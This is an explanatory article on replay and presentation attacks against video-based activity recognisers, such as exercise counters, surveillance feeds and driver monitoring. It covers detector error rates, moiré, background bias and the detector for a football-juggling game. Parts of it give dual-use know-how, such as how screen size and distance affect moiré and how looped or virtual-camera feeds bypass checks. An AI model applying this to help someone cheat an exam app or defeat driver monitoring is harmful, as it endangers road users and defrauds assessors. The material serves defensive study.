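# Replay and Presentation Attacks on Video-Based Activity Recognition

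## How a recorded video can stand in for a live action

Human activity recognition automatically identifies what a person is doing from sensor data. Some systems use accelerometers or gyroscopes that the person wears. Others use a camera and an activity recogniser, a model that takes video and outputs a label, a count or a score. A replay attack feeds a camera-based system a recording of an action so that the system accepts the action as live. In the simplest case, someone props up a phone playing a video of push-ups in front of the camera, and the push-up counter goes up.

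Few researchers have studied replay attacks on activity recognition, and most of the direct work comes from one group in Budapest around Viktor Dénes Huszár. The literature on the same attacks in face verification is much larger, and several of the concepts below come from it.

### From frames to a score

In a common design, a detector first finds the person in each frame, or a pose estimator finds joints such as the shoulders, elbows, hips and knees. The software tracks the person or joints from frame to frame, which gives a series of positions or angles. A rule or a second neural network then turns the series into a label, such as "squat", or a count, and the application turns that into points, a grade or an alarm. Some recognisers skip pose estimation and pass short clips straight to a neural network that outputs the label.

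DFRobot's *Mind+Python+Mediapipe项目* (2021) is a hobby tutorial for a jumping-jack counter that uses MediaPipe, Google's open-source pose library. The program computes the angle between the arms and the torso and the angle between the legs, and counts jumps from how the two angles change. The tutorial tests the counter on a video file from the web. Developers routinely test recognisers on recordings, but the test works because of the same weakness that a replay attack exploits. The program opens the file with the same command that would open a webcam, and every later stage receives an array of pixels with no record of its source.

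Larger systems add steps without changing this. In *联合文本和视频信息的学生身体素质自动测评模型构建*, 周, 肖 and colleagues (2025) built a fitness test for schools and universities. The system first picks out the student under test from a cluttered scene, using text features to resolve ambiguous cases. An action-recognition network then discards frames that do not belong to the exercise, and the system calculates the score from the movement of the skeleton points in the remaining frames. It processes a minute of video in 2.6 seconds, with an average accuracy of 91.22% on the researchers' own dataset. They applied it to 2.8 million students, too many for teachers to watch every clip.

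Activity recognition has uses beyond exercise. In *Live Spoofing Detection for Automatic Human Activity Recognition Applications*, Huszár and Adhikarla (2021) list medical diagnosis, care of elderly people, smart homes, automated driving, military training, crime surveillance and motion-driven games. Their own application is a game that rates football juggling. Driver monitoring also belongs on the list because it assesses what the driver is doing, although it can look like face recognition. According to the *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* page of Tesla's manual, the cabin camera monitors attentiveness and does not perform facial recognition or any other identity check.

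### Credit for an action, or cover for one

An attacker can replay a video either to get credit for an action that is not happening, such as push-ups, or to hide one that is, for example by showing an empty corridor while a person walks through it.

Huszár and Adhikarla define spoofing as a person supplying disguised or copied visual data that the algorithm reports as a successfully performed action. This definition fits games and exercise apps, where the incentive to cheat is easy to see. Sport AI Lab's *RoboCoach 使用介紹*, the guide to a school exercise app, describes tasks that teachers assign, an exam mode, and results that the device uploads to the cloud. *A method to evaluate rope-jumping skills based on smartphone and OpenPose* (Yu and Hu, 2022) cites the inclusion of rope-skipping in the Chinese middle-school entrance examination as a reason for measuring it by phone. A false count in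 such a setting could raise a student's grade.

An attacker may instead want to hide activity from a surveillance camera. *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) describes software that saves a recent recording of the scene with nobody moving in it and later substitutes it for the live feed. The recording has to be recent so that its lighting matches the current scene, since a daytime clip would not pass at night. The study concerns camera systems in general and does not test an activity recogniser, but a recogniser given this feed would output "no activity", which would be correct for the frames it received.

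In driver monitoring, the same attack can fake one action and hide another. A driver who shows the camera a recording of an attentive face makes the system classify him as watching the road and hides that he is looking at his phone.

The attacker's aim also tends to determine who he is and therefore how much of the system he controls. Someone who cheats at an exercise app is normally the legitimate user, who has the phone and as much time as he wants. He can film himself on his best day or film a better player, whereas an attacker trying to fool face verification must first get a video of the victim. A burglar facing a surveillance camera has neither the device nor the time, unless he has already broken into the network. A car owner is in between, because he can put anything he likes in front of the cabin camera but has much more difficulty reaching the car's software.

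### Where the recording enters

Face-verification researchers classify attacks by the part of the system they target, and this scheme also works well for activity recognition. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) identifies seven vulnerable points in a biometric system. Presentation attacks happen at the sensor, where the attacker shows the camera a print, a screen or a mask and touches nothing else. The other six points are inside the system, in places such as the communication channels, the matcher and the database of enrolled users. Attacking them requires access to the inner modules and, in most cases, specific knowledge of how they work. An activity recogniser usually has no database of enrolled users, so that point doesn't apply, but the distinction between attacks at the camera and attacks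 inside the system still does.

| Variant | Where the recording enters | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Screen held before the lens | In front of the camera | A display, and the camera's view of it |
| Looped or frozen feed | Between the camera and the recogniser | The cable, network link or device that carries the signal |
| Virtual camera | On the device that runs the recogniser | That device's software |
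| Generated clip | By any of these routes | The chosen route, plus a tool that produces the video |

When a screen showing an earlier recording is placed in front of a camera, the camera records a second-generation video called a recapture. Security measures behind the lens do not help, because everything there is working as designed. *FrameProv* (2020), which presents a scheme for proving where a video came from, acknowledges that an attacker could edit a video, play it on a screen and film the screen with a trusted camera, and that the result would pass verification. The scheme checks which device recorded the frames and whether anyone altered them afterwards, but not whether the scene in front of the device was live. The paper proposes adding recapture detection to the verification script.

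Huszár and Adhikarla state without qualification that activity recognisers cannot distinguish a real human from a video of one on a phone or monitor. A year later, Huszár (2022), in *Hamisítás észlelési módszerek az automatizált emberi tevékenység felismerésben*, claims only that they cannot do so in many cases. The earlier paper supports its claim with a side-by-side demonstration in which the same detector finds body parts on both a live player and a replayed one. This shows that the attack can work, but it does not measure the success rate across recognisers, screens and distances.

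Video matters more for attacks on activity recognition than for attacks on face recognition. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues treat replay as a more sophisticated version of the photo attack, harder to detect because it reproduces blinking and mouth movement as well as the look of the face. A printed photograph can be enough to fool an unprotected face recognition system, but it won't fool a push-up counter because it shows no movement. Photographs are still a threat when the activity consists mostly of keeping still, as with a driver watching the road.

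Feed substitution replaces the camera's signal after the lens, so the video has none of the traces that filming a screen would leave. A looped feed repeats a stretch of earlier video, and a frozen feed repeats a single frame. A virtual camera substitutes the feed inside the phone or computer. It is a program that the operating system lists as a camera, but it delivers a file or some other stream. Against these attacks, Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues suggest ordinary cybersecurity that protects the channels, equipment and perimeter, rather than the biometric techniques needed for presentation attacks.

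Unlike the rest, a generated clip shows an action that nobody performed, so strictly there is no earlier event to replay. The attacker still has to get the clip to the recogniser, either by showing it to the camera or by inserting it into the video feed after the camera. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues similarly note that deepfakes, videos in which software has swapped one person's face for another's, could count as photo, video or even mask attacks, depending on how the attacker presents them.

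### Why this differs from an adversarial perturbation

Much of the research on fooling vision models concerns adversarial perturbations. These are changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a model output the wrong label. For example, adding the right noise to a clip of someone walking can make a model label it "running". The attack exploits the boundary the model has learned between classes, and the attacker usually needs either the model itself or many chances to query it.

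When someone replays a video of a person juggling a ball, "juggling" is still the correct label for the frames. But the application also assumes that the frames show the space in front of the camera at that moment, which is false. The recogniser's designers never trained it to check this assumption, and its output has no field to report whether the assumption holds.

Training on perturbed images can make it harder to push a classifier across a decision boundary, but it does not protect against a replay, which crosses no boundary. Greater accuracy does not help either. A recogniser that works better with blur, poor light and odd camera angles will probably also work better with a slightly degraded picture of a screen, which makes the attacker's work easier. Protection requires a separate check for whether the video is a replay. Huszár and Adhikarla use a replay detector that receives the same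 video in parallel with the recogniser and reports an attack whether or not the recogniser has found an activity.

An attacker could in principle combine the two attacks by adding a perturbation to the recording. The replay detector is itself a classifier, so the perturbation could push the recording across its decision boundary and make it pass as live.

### Counting a detector's errors

A replay detector typically outputs a score, and a threshold on that score separates "live" from "replay". The detector can mistake a replay for a live recording or a live recording for a replay. The names for the two error rates come from ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for detecting presentation attacks on biometric systems. A bona fide sample is a live, honest recording.

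APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = attacks accepted as live ÷ all attacks in the test

BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = bona fide samples rejected as attacks ÷ all bona fide samples in the test

Researchers often add the half-total error rate, which is the plain average of the two at a fixed threshold:

HTER = (APCER + BPCER) ÷ 2

Huszár and Adhikarla apply all three from biometrics to activity recognition, and liken APCER to the false acceptance rate and BPCER to the false rejection rate. The analogy holds, but a false acceptance here means that the detector accepted a recording, quite possibly of the right person, whereas in face verification it usually means that the system accepted the wrong person.

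With a stricter threshold, the detector misses fewer replays but rejects more honest users. An operator most needs to know how many of the alarms are correct, but none of the three figures gives this, because it depends on how common replays are.

In a constructed example, an exercise app records 10,000 sessions, 1% of them are replays, and the detector has an APCER and a BPCER of 5% each. The 1% is an assumption, but the error rates are plausible because *Securing Phygital Gameplay*, a later study of replays in a juggling game, reports an accuracy of about 95% for its detector.

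| | Flagged as replay | Accepted as live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest sessions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 replays. It also flags 495 honest users, so only 95 of 590 alarms are correct, about 16%. Accepted sessions, on the other hand, are almost all genuine: 5 replays among 9,410, or one in about 1,900. With *r* for the share of sessions that are replays, the general relation is:

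share of correct alarms = *r*(1 − APCER) ÷ [*r*(1 − APCER) + (1 − *r*) × BPCER]

If replays made up 10% of sessions, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In a test set with equal numbers of replays and live clips, 95% would be correct, which is why a detector can look so much better in the laboratory than in service.

The example also shows that detectors with the same HTER can differ greatly in how many of their alarms are correct. At an HTER of 5%, a detector with an APCER of 9% and a BPCER of 1% catches 91 replays and flags 99 honest users, so nearly half its alarms are correct. With the two rates reversed, it catches 99 replays but flags 891 honest users, and one alarm in ten is correct. When attacks are rare, lowering the BPCER does far more to make alarms reliable than catching the last few replays.

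An APCER depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If a quarter of the test replays came from a display that beats the detector 20% of the time, and the detector caught every replay from the other displays, the pooled APCER would be 5%. An attacker who used the first display would still succeed 20% of the time. Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per clip or per session, and a BPCER of 5% per short clip is much worse than 5% per session. If a session contained 20 clips, a single alarm flagged the whole session and the errors were independent, the system would flag 64% of honest sessions. Errors within a session tend to occur together because the same background, such as a glossy wall, is present throughout, so the true figure would be lower than 64% but still above 5%.

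The harm from a false alarm depends on the consequences. Repeating the exercise takes a minute. Under the rules in China University of Petroleum's *纪律警示｜阳光课外跑严肃打击作弊行为，这些红线绝对不能碰！* (2026), a notice to students about a compulsory running app, a student confirmed to have cheated gets a zero for the term's running score and an entry in their file.

### Reported cases in products

That notice is also a fair guide to how people cheat on exercise apps. It forbids students to have someone else run for them, cover the distance on an electric bike, shake the phone, or falsify their location with virtual-positioning software, modified phones and emulators. These methods target GPS and motion sensors rather than cameras, but the distinction between presentation attacks and feed substitution still applies. Shaking the phone gives a working sensor a false motion, while virtual positioning replaces the sensor's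 signal.

There is no known documented case of a replay attack on a camera-based exercise counter. *Securing Phygital Gameplay* treats deceptive replays as a threat to digital sport, but its abstract doesn't name any player who used one. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that these counters are safe, because a successful replay looks like an ordinary good score and app companies have little reason to publicise the replays they catch.

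In June 2026 several outlets, relaying an article in *Wired*, reported that some drivers in China place gadgets, mostly doll heads, in front of the cabin camera of their Teslas to fool the driver monitoring system. Miami Herald's *People Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Tesla's Driver Monitoring System* (2026) also mentions photographs, lenticular prints that seem to blink as the viewing angle changes, and small screens that loop a video of a naturally moving, blinking face. The doll heads are presentation attacks that use no recording, while the looping video is a replay attack on a deployed activity recogniser.

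Tesla gauges attention from the position of the driver's head and eyes, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*, so an object with a forward-facing face can be enough to fool the system. One driver told *Wired* that he had used a doll head for 250 miles of a 400-mile trip and had gone 30 minutes without an interruption, though this is only one man's account. The articles support the claim that drivers also use screens playing looped video, but they don't show how well the screens work, because they describe no specific drive and give no duration or success rate.

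In August 2026 China's market regulator announced a recall of 2.74 million Tesla cars to strengthen attention monitoring. Gulf News' *Tesla's China recall* connects the recall with the doll heads, but Centrum.cz's *Řidiči Tesly oklamali autopilota figurkou Dwayne Johnsona* (2026) points out that the regulator's notice mentions no figurine or other dummy. The regulator faulted the existing attention check, which relied mainly on the torque of a hand on the steering wheel. The recall adds monitoring by the cabin camera through a software update, and this is the kind of check that the dolls and looping screens target.

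New cars in Europe will have the same kind of camera. Auto.cz's *Řidiči přechytračují kamery hlídající pozornost. Stačí plastová hlavička* reports that the European Union requires attention monitoring in all newly registered cars from July 2026. It also cites specialists who criticize Tesla's system for lacking the live-face detection of an average smartphone.

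## Why a recognition model gives a filmed screen the same label as a live action

Developers train an activity recogniser on clips that people have labelled with the name of an action, such as "push-up" or "golf swing". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error in the labels it predicts. The error depends only on the name of the action, so telling a filmed person from a filmed screen would not reduce it, and training does not push the model to learn the difference.

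Some training clips show screens, and these probably make the model more likely to give a filmed screen the same label as a live action. Large action datasets come mostly from web video, and someone who labels a clip of a television showing a dancer is likely to choose "dancing".

Every training clip is a recording, so a model cannot learn from these clips to tell whether an action is happening now. At most, it could learn to tell whether the camera filmed a person directly. Even that would not help against feed substitution, which can deliver the original frames unchanged and so get the same label. A filmed screen is less certain to get the same label, because the second camera changes the picture. It does so only if the cues the model relies on remain in the new recording.

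### Background, objects and movement

A replay that fills the camera's view shows the same body, movement, objects and background as the original clip. A recogniser often relies on features other than movement, but it is likely to give the replay the same label whichever of these it uses.

Lyu, Qiu and Yuille (2020), in *Identity Preserve Transform*, tested a Temporal Segment Network, a leading type of video classifier at the time, on UCF101, a collection of short clips of 101 actions. They used another network to find the people in each clip. Then they made one version with everything except the people blacked out, and another with only the people blacked out. For each action they calculated how much of its original accuracy the classifier lost:

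accuracy lost = (original accuracy − accuracy on masked clips) ÷ original accuracy

| Action | Lost when only the people are visible | Lost when only the background is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Golf swing | 100% | 2.1% |
| Archery | 95.7% | 6.4% |
| Applying eye makeup | 4.1% | 100% |
| Shaving a beard | 2% | 94% |

The classifier recognised golf almost as well with the golfer blacked out, but couldn't recognise it from the golfer alone. Heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each label highlighted the white line on the lawn for golf and the bow for archery. The classifier could recognise makeup and shaving from the people alone, but the maps highlighted the face, the eye brush and the mouth, which suggests that it was using appearance more than movement. Blacking out most of a picture produces frames unlike any in the training set, which may account for some of the lost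 accuracy but can't explain why the classifier did so well on golf without a golfer.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) later tested the same weakness without black masks. It used videos that show a person doing one action against a background that belongs to another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The models chose from five answers, including the person's action and the action that normally goes with the background, so a random guess would pick each 20% of the time.

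| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a video classifier | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP, an image-text model given one frame | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2, an image-text model given one frame | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, a video-language model | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B, a video-language model | 45.7% | 48.4% |

A video-language model is a language model that also takes video frames as input and answers questions about them. The two tested relied on the background less than the older types of model did, but they still chose the background's action more often than the person's. Increasing the model from 8 to 78 billion parameters helped it recognise the person's action but barely reduced the background errors, whereas giving it more frames improved both. The bias was strongest for distinctive settings. When CLIP chose among all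 400 actions in the dataset, it answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos with a weather-forecast background, whatever the person was doing. *InstrAct* (2026), which concerns instructional videos, still lists scenery and object appearance as known shortcuts in video-language models.

A classifier that relies this heavily on the setting might label even a still photograph of a golf course "golf swing". A replay is also easier to get past such a model than an acted imitation, because it shows the setting as well as the action. In a separate test on mimed actions, which lack the usual setting, Slow-Only chose the correct label out of all classes for only 6.3% of the clips.

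Removing the background bias would not stop replays. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on the segmented person alone, using a smaller set of 50 actions. Background errors fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but accuracy on ordinary clips also fell, from 49.9% to 23.5%. A replay shows the person as well as the background, so it would still contain the information this version uses.

Making a model depend less on the background could help an attacker who uses a small screen. When a phone held up in a living room shows a golfer on a lawn, most of the camera's view is still living room, so a model that depends on the background might label the clip as something people do in living rooms. A system that first finds the person and crops the picture around him would remove the room, which is the cue that something is wrong. Many recognisers find the person first, but no one appears to have tested whether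 this helps the attack.

### Recognisers that use joint positions

A recogniser that works from joint positions discards nearly everything in the picture that could reveal a screen. A full-HD colour frame contains about 6.2 million values (1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 colours). If a pose estimator returns 17 joints, a common number, the later stages receive 34 coordinates, which don't record glare, moiré or the edge of the screen.

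The pose estimator receives the full picture, and a poor copy can make it misplace an ankle or fail to detect a hand. The exercise counter may then miss a repetition, but it treats the missing joint as it would in any bad footage of a live person.

Many exercise counters work from angles, which do not depend on the size of the figure, so a person on a phone close to the lens can give the same angles as a person across the room. Turning the screen away from the camera distorts the angles, but only slightly when the turn is small. A 20-degree turn narrows the picture to about 94% of its width, if perspective is ignored. An arm raised at 45 degrees then appears at about 47 degrees, well within the tolerance that a counter needs to work with different people and camera positions.

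Some pose estimators also output a depth for each joint. With a single ordinary camera, they infer this depth from how bodies usually look in pictures, so they can assign a convincing three-dimensional pose to a person on a flat screen.

### Tolerance of colour, blur and compression

Refilming changes colours, softens edges and usually adds another round of video compression. Training tends to make recognisers less sensitive to these changes, because the same action may appear in good and bad footage under the same label. Developers often add variety through data augmentation, which means altering training clips, such as by blurring them or shifting their colours, while keeping their labels.

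Lyu and colleagues express the aim mathematically. They write a video as *G*(*p*, *θ*), where *p* is the person's motion and *θ* stands for everything that should not affect the label, such as background, viewpoint and lighting. If *τ* is any change to *θ*, a good model *f* should satisfy:

*f*(*G*(*p*, *τ*(*θ*))) = *f*(*G*(*p*, *θ*))

Refilming a screen changes only the look of the picture and leaves the motion intact, so it should not change the label a recogniser gives. By this standard, a recogniser that labelled a replay differently from the live action would be worse at its task.

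Real models fall short of this ideal. When Lyu and colleagues altered the UCF101 test clips, the accuracy of the Temporal Segment Network fell from 86.3% by these amounts:

| Change to the clips | Accuracy | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 83.9% | 2.4 |
| Evening out the brightness distribution | 75.4% | 10.9 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 71.3% | 15.0 |
| Added noise | 62.0% | 24.4 |
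| Rotation by 25 degrees | 59.1% | 27.2 |

The small loss from blur favours the attacker. The larger losses from noise and missing colour suggest that a bad enough copy, such as one of a dim screen filmed in a dark room, would often get the wrong label. But the model would still not have detected the replay, and an attacker who gets no credit can try again with a better screen. The network dates from before 2020, so these figures may overstate how fragile current models are.

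Training does not necessarily erase traces of how a picture was captured and processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the numbers. With CLIP-type encoders, the classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy, even though many of these changes are hard for a person to see. With 95% of each picture masked to hide its content, the classifier identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every CLIP-type encoder and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance.

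The traces were strongest in the CLIP-type encoders, and the experiments suggest that this is because their training lacked strong augmentation. Ramos and colleagues studied still images and did not test refilmed screens, but refilming a screen changes a picture more than a slight change in compression does. A recogniser built on such an encoder may therefore already contain evidence of a replay in its internal numbers, but its final layer, which produces the label, was never trained to use it. If that evidence is there, a developer could train a replay detector on the same numbers with little extra computation.

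### How moiré forms and how resizing removes it

Moiré is the best-known trace of a filmed screen. A display is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue sub-pixels. A camera sensor is also a grid, with a red, green or blue filter over each light-sensitive site. When the display's grid is too fine for the sensor to record, it appears in the picture as a coarser pattern that is not on the screen, an effect called aliasing. *MoCHA-former* (Sung, Roh and colleagues, 2025) identifies aliasing between the colour filters and the sub-pixels as the main cause of moiré in filmed screens.

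In a hypothetical example, a display 3,840 pixels wide fills 1,800 pixels of a full-HD camera frame. Each display pixel has a bright centre and a dark edge, so brightness goes through one cycle per display pixel. To capture this pattern, the camera would have to record 3,840 ÷ 1,800 = 2.133 cycles per camera pixel. It can record at most 0.5, because a cycle needs at least one bright and one dark camera pixel.

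The display's pattern repeats 2.133 times from one camera pixel to the next. The two whole cycles don't affect the recorded brightness, because the pattern is back where it started after each one. The camera therefore records the same values as it would for a pattern with 0.133 cycles per pixel, which completes one cycle every 7.5 pixels. Each cycle appears in the picture as a stripe, making 240 stripes across the display.

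Recognition networks rarely take full-HD frames. If the software shrinks the frame from 1,080 lines to 224, a typical input size, each new pixel is as wide as 4.82 old ones. The stripes now have a frequency of 0.133 × 4.82, or about 0.64 cycles per pixel, which is above the limit of 0.5. The display is now only 373 pixels wide, too few to show 240 separate stripes. Good resizing software averages neighbouring pixels before it discards any, which removes the stripes. Software that skips the averaging would alias them a second time, into a stripe about every 2.8 pixels.

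The result depends heavily on how much of the frame the display fills:

| Camera pixels filled by the display | Stripe spacing in the full frame | Cycles per pixel after shrinking | Result of a filtered resize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 7.5 pixels | 0.64 | Stripes removed |
| 1,900 | 47.5 pixels | 0.10 | Stripes remain |
| 1,600, all sensor sites | 2.5 pixels | 1.93 | Stripes removed |
| 1,600, red sites only | 10 pixels | 0.48 | Stripes barely remain |

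After this much shrinking, stripes survive only if they are more than about 9.6 pixels apart in the original frame. Moving the camera slightly closer, so that the display fills 1,900 pixels instead of 1,800, is enough to produce stripes that far apart.

The last row of the table shows the effect of the colour filter, which the basic calculation ignores. In the usual filter layout, red sites occupy only every second column, so the camera samples red on a coarser grid and red aliases differently. At 1,600 pixels, the red stripes are four times as far apart as those on the full grid. The display's red, green and blue sub-pixels sit side by side, which also shifts the stripes in each colour relative to the others and gives moiré its coloured fringes.

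The calculation also treats each camera pixel as a point, but real pixels average the light that falls across their width. If they averaged over their full width, the stripes at 1,800 pixels would keep about 6% of the contrast of the display's grid. The broad stripes at 1,900 pixels would keep only about 1%, so the stripes that best survive resizing may be too faint to matter. Lens blur and video compression would weaken them further. The example also assumes a flat display that faces the camera squarely and varies in brightness in only one direction.

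In real footage, the strength and shape of moiré vary within a single frame because of perspective, lens defects and the camera's image processing. Sung and colleagues measured two other effects in video datasets made for research on removing moiré. In a clean picture, the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, but in ordinary processed video with moiré this correlation dropped to about 35% of its clean value. A measure of the difference between adjacent frames was also 16% higher on average with moiré, and its variance was more than three times as high. These datasets were chosen to contain plenty of moiré, so a typical replay may show less.

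Huszár and Adhikarla caution that high-definition displays can weaken moiré patterns and that recognisable patterns are not always present. Clear moiré is good evidence of a screen, but a picture without it could still be a replay. A replay detector is most likely to find moiré if it examines the frame before resizing, or small patches cropped at full resolution. This matters for the detector in the football-juggling game, whose input is only 64 × 64 pixels. Moiré can also interfere with deepfake detectors. Displays also leave traces over time, which an event camera can detect.

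### Tests on re-photographed pictures

There are good reasons to believe the explanation so far, but none of the studies discussed here measured how often a standard recogniser gives an action clip the same label after the clip is played on a screen and filmed. The closest measurements come from still pictures of objects.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures on a large screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them under different lighting and camera settings to test how robust image classifiers are to such variation. The correct label for a photograph of a screen showing a dog was still "dog", so the behaviour that a replay attack exploits counts as robustness in this benchmark.

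Baek and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection methods, which score how unlike the training data each picture is. The scores for pictures re-photographed from a screen spread over the whole range from ordinary to strange, so no threshold would separate them cleanly. Many of the photographs were also badly over- or underexposed, and the study was not designed to isolate the effect of the screen. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on a general novelty detector to catch replays.

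How a picture is re-photographed can greatly affect how accurately a model classifies it. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed the same 20 pictures at two sizes and photographed each print at two zoom settings. With automatic exposure, 12 classifier configurations averaged 53.9% accuracy on small prints in a wide view and 60.9% on the same prints zoomed in. On large prints, they averaged 86.3% in the wide view and 87.6% zoomed in. Print size made much more difference than zoom, partly because small prints lost fine detail and showed more printing artefacts.

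Twenty printed pictures are a small sample, and unlike a screen, paper has no pixel grid and can't show movement. But the results suggest that a single success rate for replay attacks would mean little unless it were reported with the screen's size and distance from the camera, both of which an attacker can usually choose.

### Phantom objects in front of cars

Tests on car cameras show that commercial systems can mistake a displayed object for a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X. They call a projected or displayed picture a phantom if the system treats it as a real object. In one test, they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it at 18 miles per hour with cruise control on. The car detected a pedestrian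 and braked to 14 miles per hour.

In another test, reported in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into an advertisement for 500 milliseconds and played the advertisement on a 42-inch television standing in the road. A Tesla driving on Autopilot stopped. Their project page gives 125 milliseconds for a stop sign in a billboard advertisement, so the published accounts disagree on how long the sign appeared. In separate tests with projected signs, the car detected every sign that stayed visible for more than 416 milliseconds.

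The Model X braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors should have detected nothing where the picture showed a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues, who had no access to Tesla's code, believe the designers preferred an unnecessary stop to a collision. The braking therefore reflects a decision about safety as well as an error in vision. The designers of an exercise app have no comparable reason to act on a doubtful detection.

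Nassi and colleagues explain this in the same way as the argument about training labels. Object detectors learn to match shapes, outlines and colours, which a phantom reproduces, and their training sets contain no projections labelled as fake. The researchers tested this explanation indirectly by building a separate checker, GhostBusters, trained on real and projected road signs. Four small networks examine the light from the sign, its surface, its surroundings and its apparent depth, and a fifth combines their findings. At a threshold that produced no false alarms in the test, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the cases it was meant to detect. The camera images evidently contained enough information to separate real signs from projected ones, but the ordinary detectors had not learned to use it.

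In the same experiments, seven road-sign detectors running without the checker accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the projected signs. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had used a sign detector to find and crop the signs, which favours signs that detectors recognise. The signs were also projected at night, so the acceptance rates and the success of GhostBusters may not carry over to a person on a bright phone screen.

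A road sign is a static object, and none of these tests involved recognising an action. They are relevant to activity recognition mainly because many recognisers first detect a person, and Nassi and colleagues also show a standard detector marking people in advertisements as pedestrians.

### Video-language models

Video-language models could in principle do better, since they can answer questions about a whole scene, including whether part of it is on a screen. Apparently no published study has tested whether they detect the screen when they identify an action. Studies of related abilities report mixed results.

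*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that models such as CLIP often struggle to distinguish real objects from look-alikes. The researchers also averaged the differences between CLIP's internal representations of real objects and of look-alikes to estimate a general direction from one to the other. This again raises the possibility that a model encodes some of the relevant information without using it in its answers. However, the finding applies only loosely to screens, because a look-alike is still a solid object in the room.

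A screen in a room can also put two people in the picture, one live and one recorded. *ActionLens* (2026) tested 20 models on videos of two people, with 6,701 questions about who was doing what. On a shared set of 1,194 questions, the best open-weight model scored 25 percentage points below the human reference. Of 16 models, 13 chose the other person's action more often than random guessing would. Both people in these videos were physically present, but a model with this weakness might also credit a player with the performance of a better player on a television beside him, even if it correctly identified the television.

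The wording of the question may affect the label. Zhou and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person and ignore the background reduced its background errors by 4.75 percentage points, and that automatically optimised prompts reduced them by up to 9.85 points. An operator could likewise ask whether the person is on a screen before asking what he is doing. But these prompts addressed a different problem, and newer models may respond differently.

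The closest test of live objects against screens comes from robotics. *PointVLA* (2025) is about vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and an instruction. The researchers replaced a bottle of laundry detergent on a conveyor belt with a picture of it on a screen. From the robot's overhead camera, the picture closely resembled the real bottle. OpenVLA and DexVLA, which used only ordinary camera images, tried to grasp it, and DexVLA kept trying after it had failed. PointVLA, which adds depth camera measurements to DexVLA, did not reach for the picture. The paper does not give the number of attempts, so the failure rate is unknown.

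An activity recogniser could use a depth camera to detect a flat screen. Huszár and Adhikarla chose not to depend on one for their juggling game because players' phones may not have it.

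## The football-juggling game

SQILLER is a phone game that films a player juggling a football and rates the performance. In 2021 Huszár and Adhikarla built a replay detector for it. To their knowledge, their study was the first on detecting replays in video-based activity recognition. Earlier detectors mostly dealt with face verification, where the user is close to the camera and looks into it. A juggler stands further away, moves fast enough to blur the picture and sometimes hides his face behind the ball.

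The study is rare direct evidence about activity recognition, but it is small. Both researchers worked for Teqball Kft., a company in Budapest. Because of licensing and privacy law, they release the 2021 data only on request, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

### Players, monitors and images

The game's recogniser starts with YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a network that finds several kinds of object in a picture in a single pass and is fast enough for a phone. Huszár and Adhikarla trained it to find 13 body parts and the ball. The software uses the positions of the body parts and ball to recognise events, such as the ball hitting the right knee. A later stage rates the performance so that players can compare their skills.

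The training images came from videos of 38 players aged 8 to 40, one video per player, filmed in varied places and lighting with seven models of iPhone. The paper's introduction mentions 30 users, but the later sections have 38, so the 30 is probably a mistake. People marked the body parts and the ball by hand in almost 50,500 full-HD frames from the videos. That is about 1,300 frames per player, or 44 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Because neighbouring frames differ very little, the number of players indicates the variety of the data better than the number of frames does.

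Huszár and Adhikarla made the replays by filming the same videos as they played on three screens: a 27-inch 4K Dell monitor, a 15-inch full-HD Lenovo laptop and a 13-inch MacBook Pro. This gave another 50,500 images. They didn't use a phone or tablet, although the paper's example of an attack on a surveillance camera is a video played on a phone.

Refilming the same videos means that every player, room and shirt appears both live and replayed, so the network cannot learn to associate a particular background with replays. It could still learn to recognise the camera that filmed the replays. The paper lists the iPhones that filmed the live videos but not the device that refilmed the monitors. If one device filmed all the replays, its sharpness and colours would have appeared in every replay, whichever monitor was used.

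The paper's only direct evidence that the game accepts a replay is a side-by-side demonstration, with no acceptance rate. Huszár and Adhikarla also used YOLO, trained on live images, to find the players' heads in the refilmed videos. It must have found enough of them to produce a training set, which is some indirect evidence, but they do not report how many it missed, and detecting a head does not show that the game would count a touch of the ball. The error rates below apply only to the replay detector. An attack on the whole game succeeds only if the recogniser also counts the replayed touches, and nobody has published how often it does.

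### Four versions of the detector

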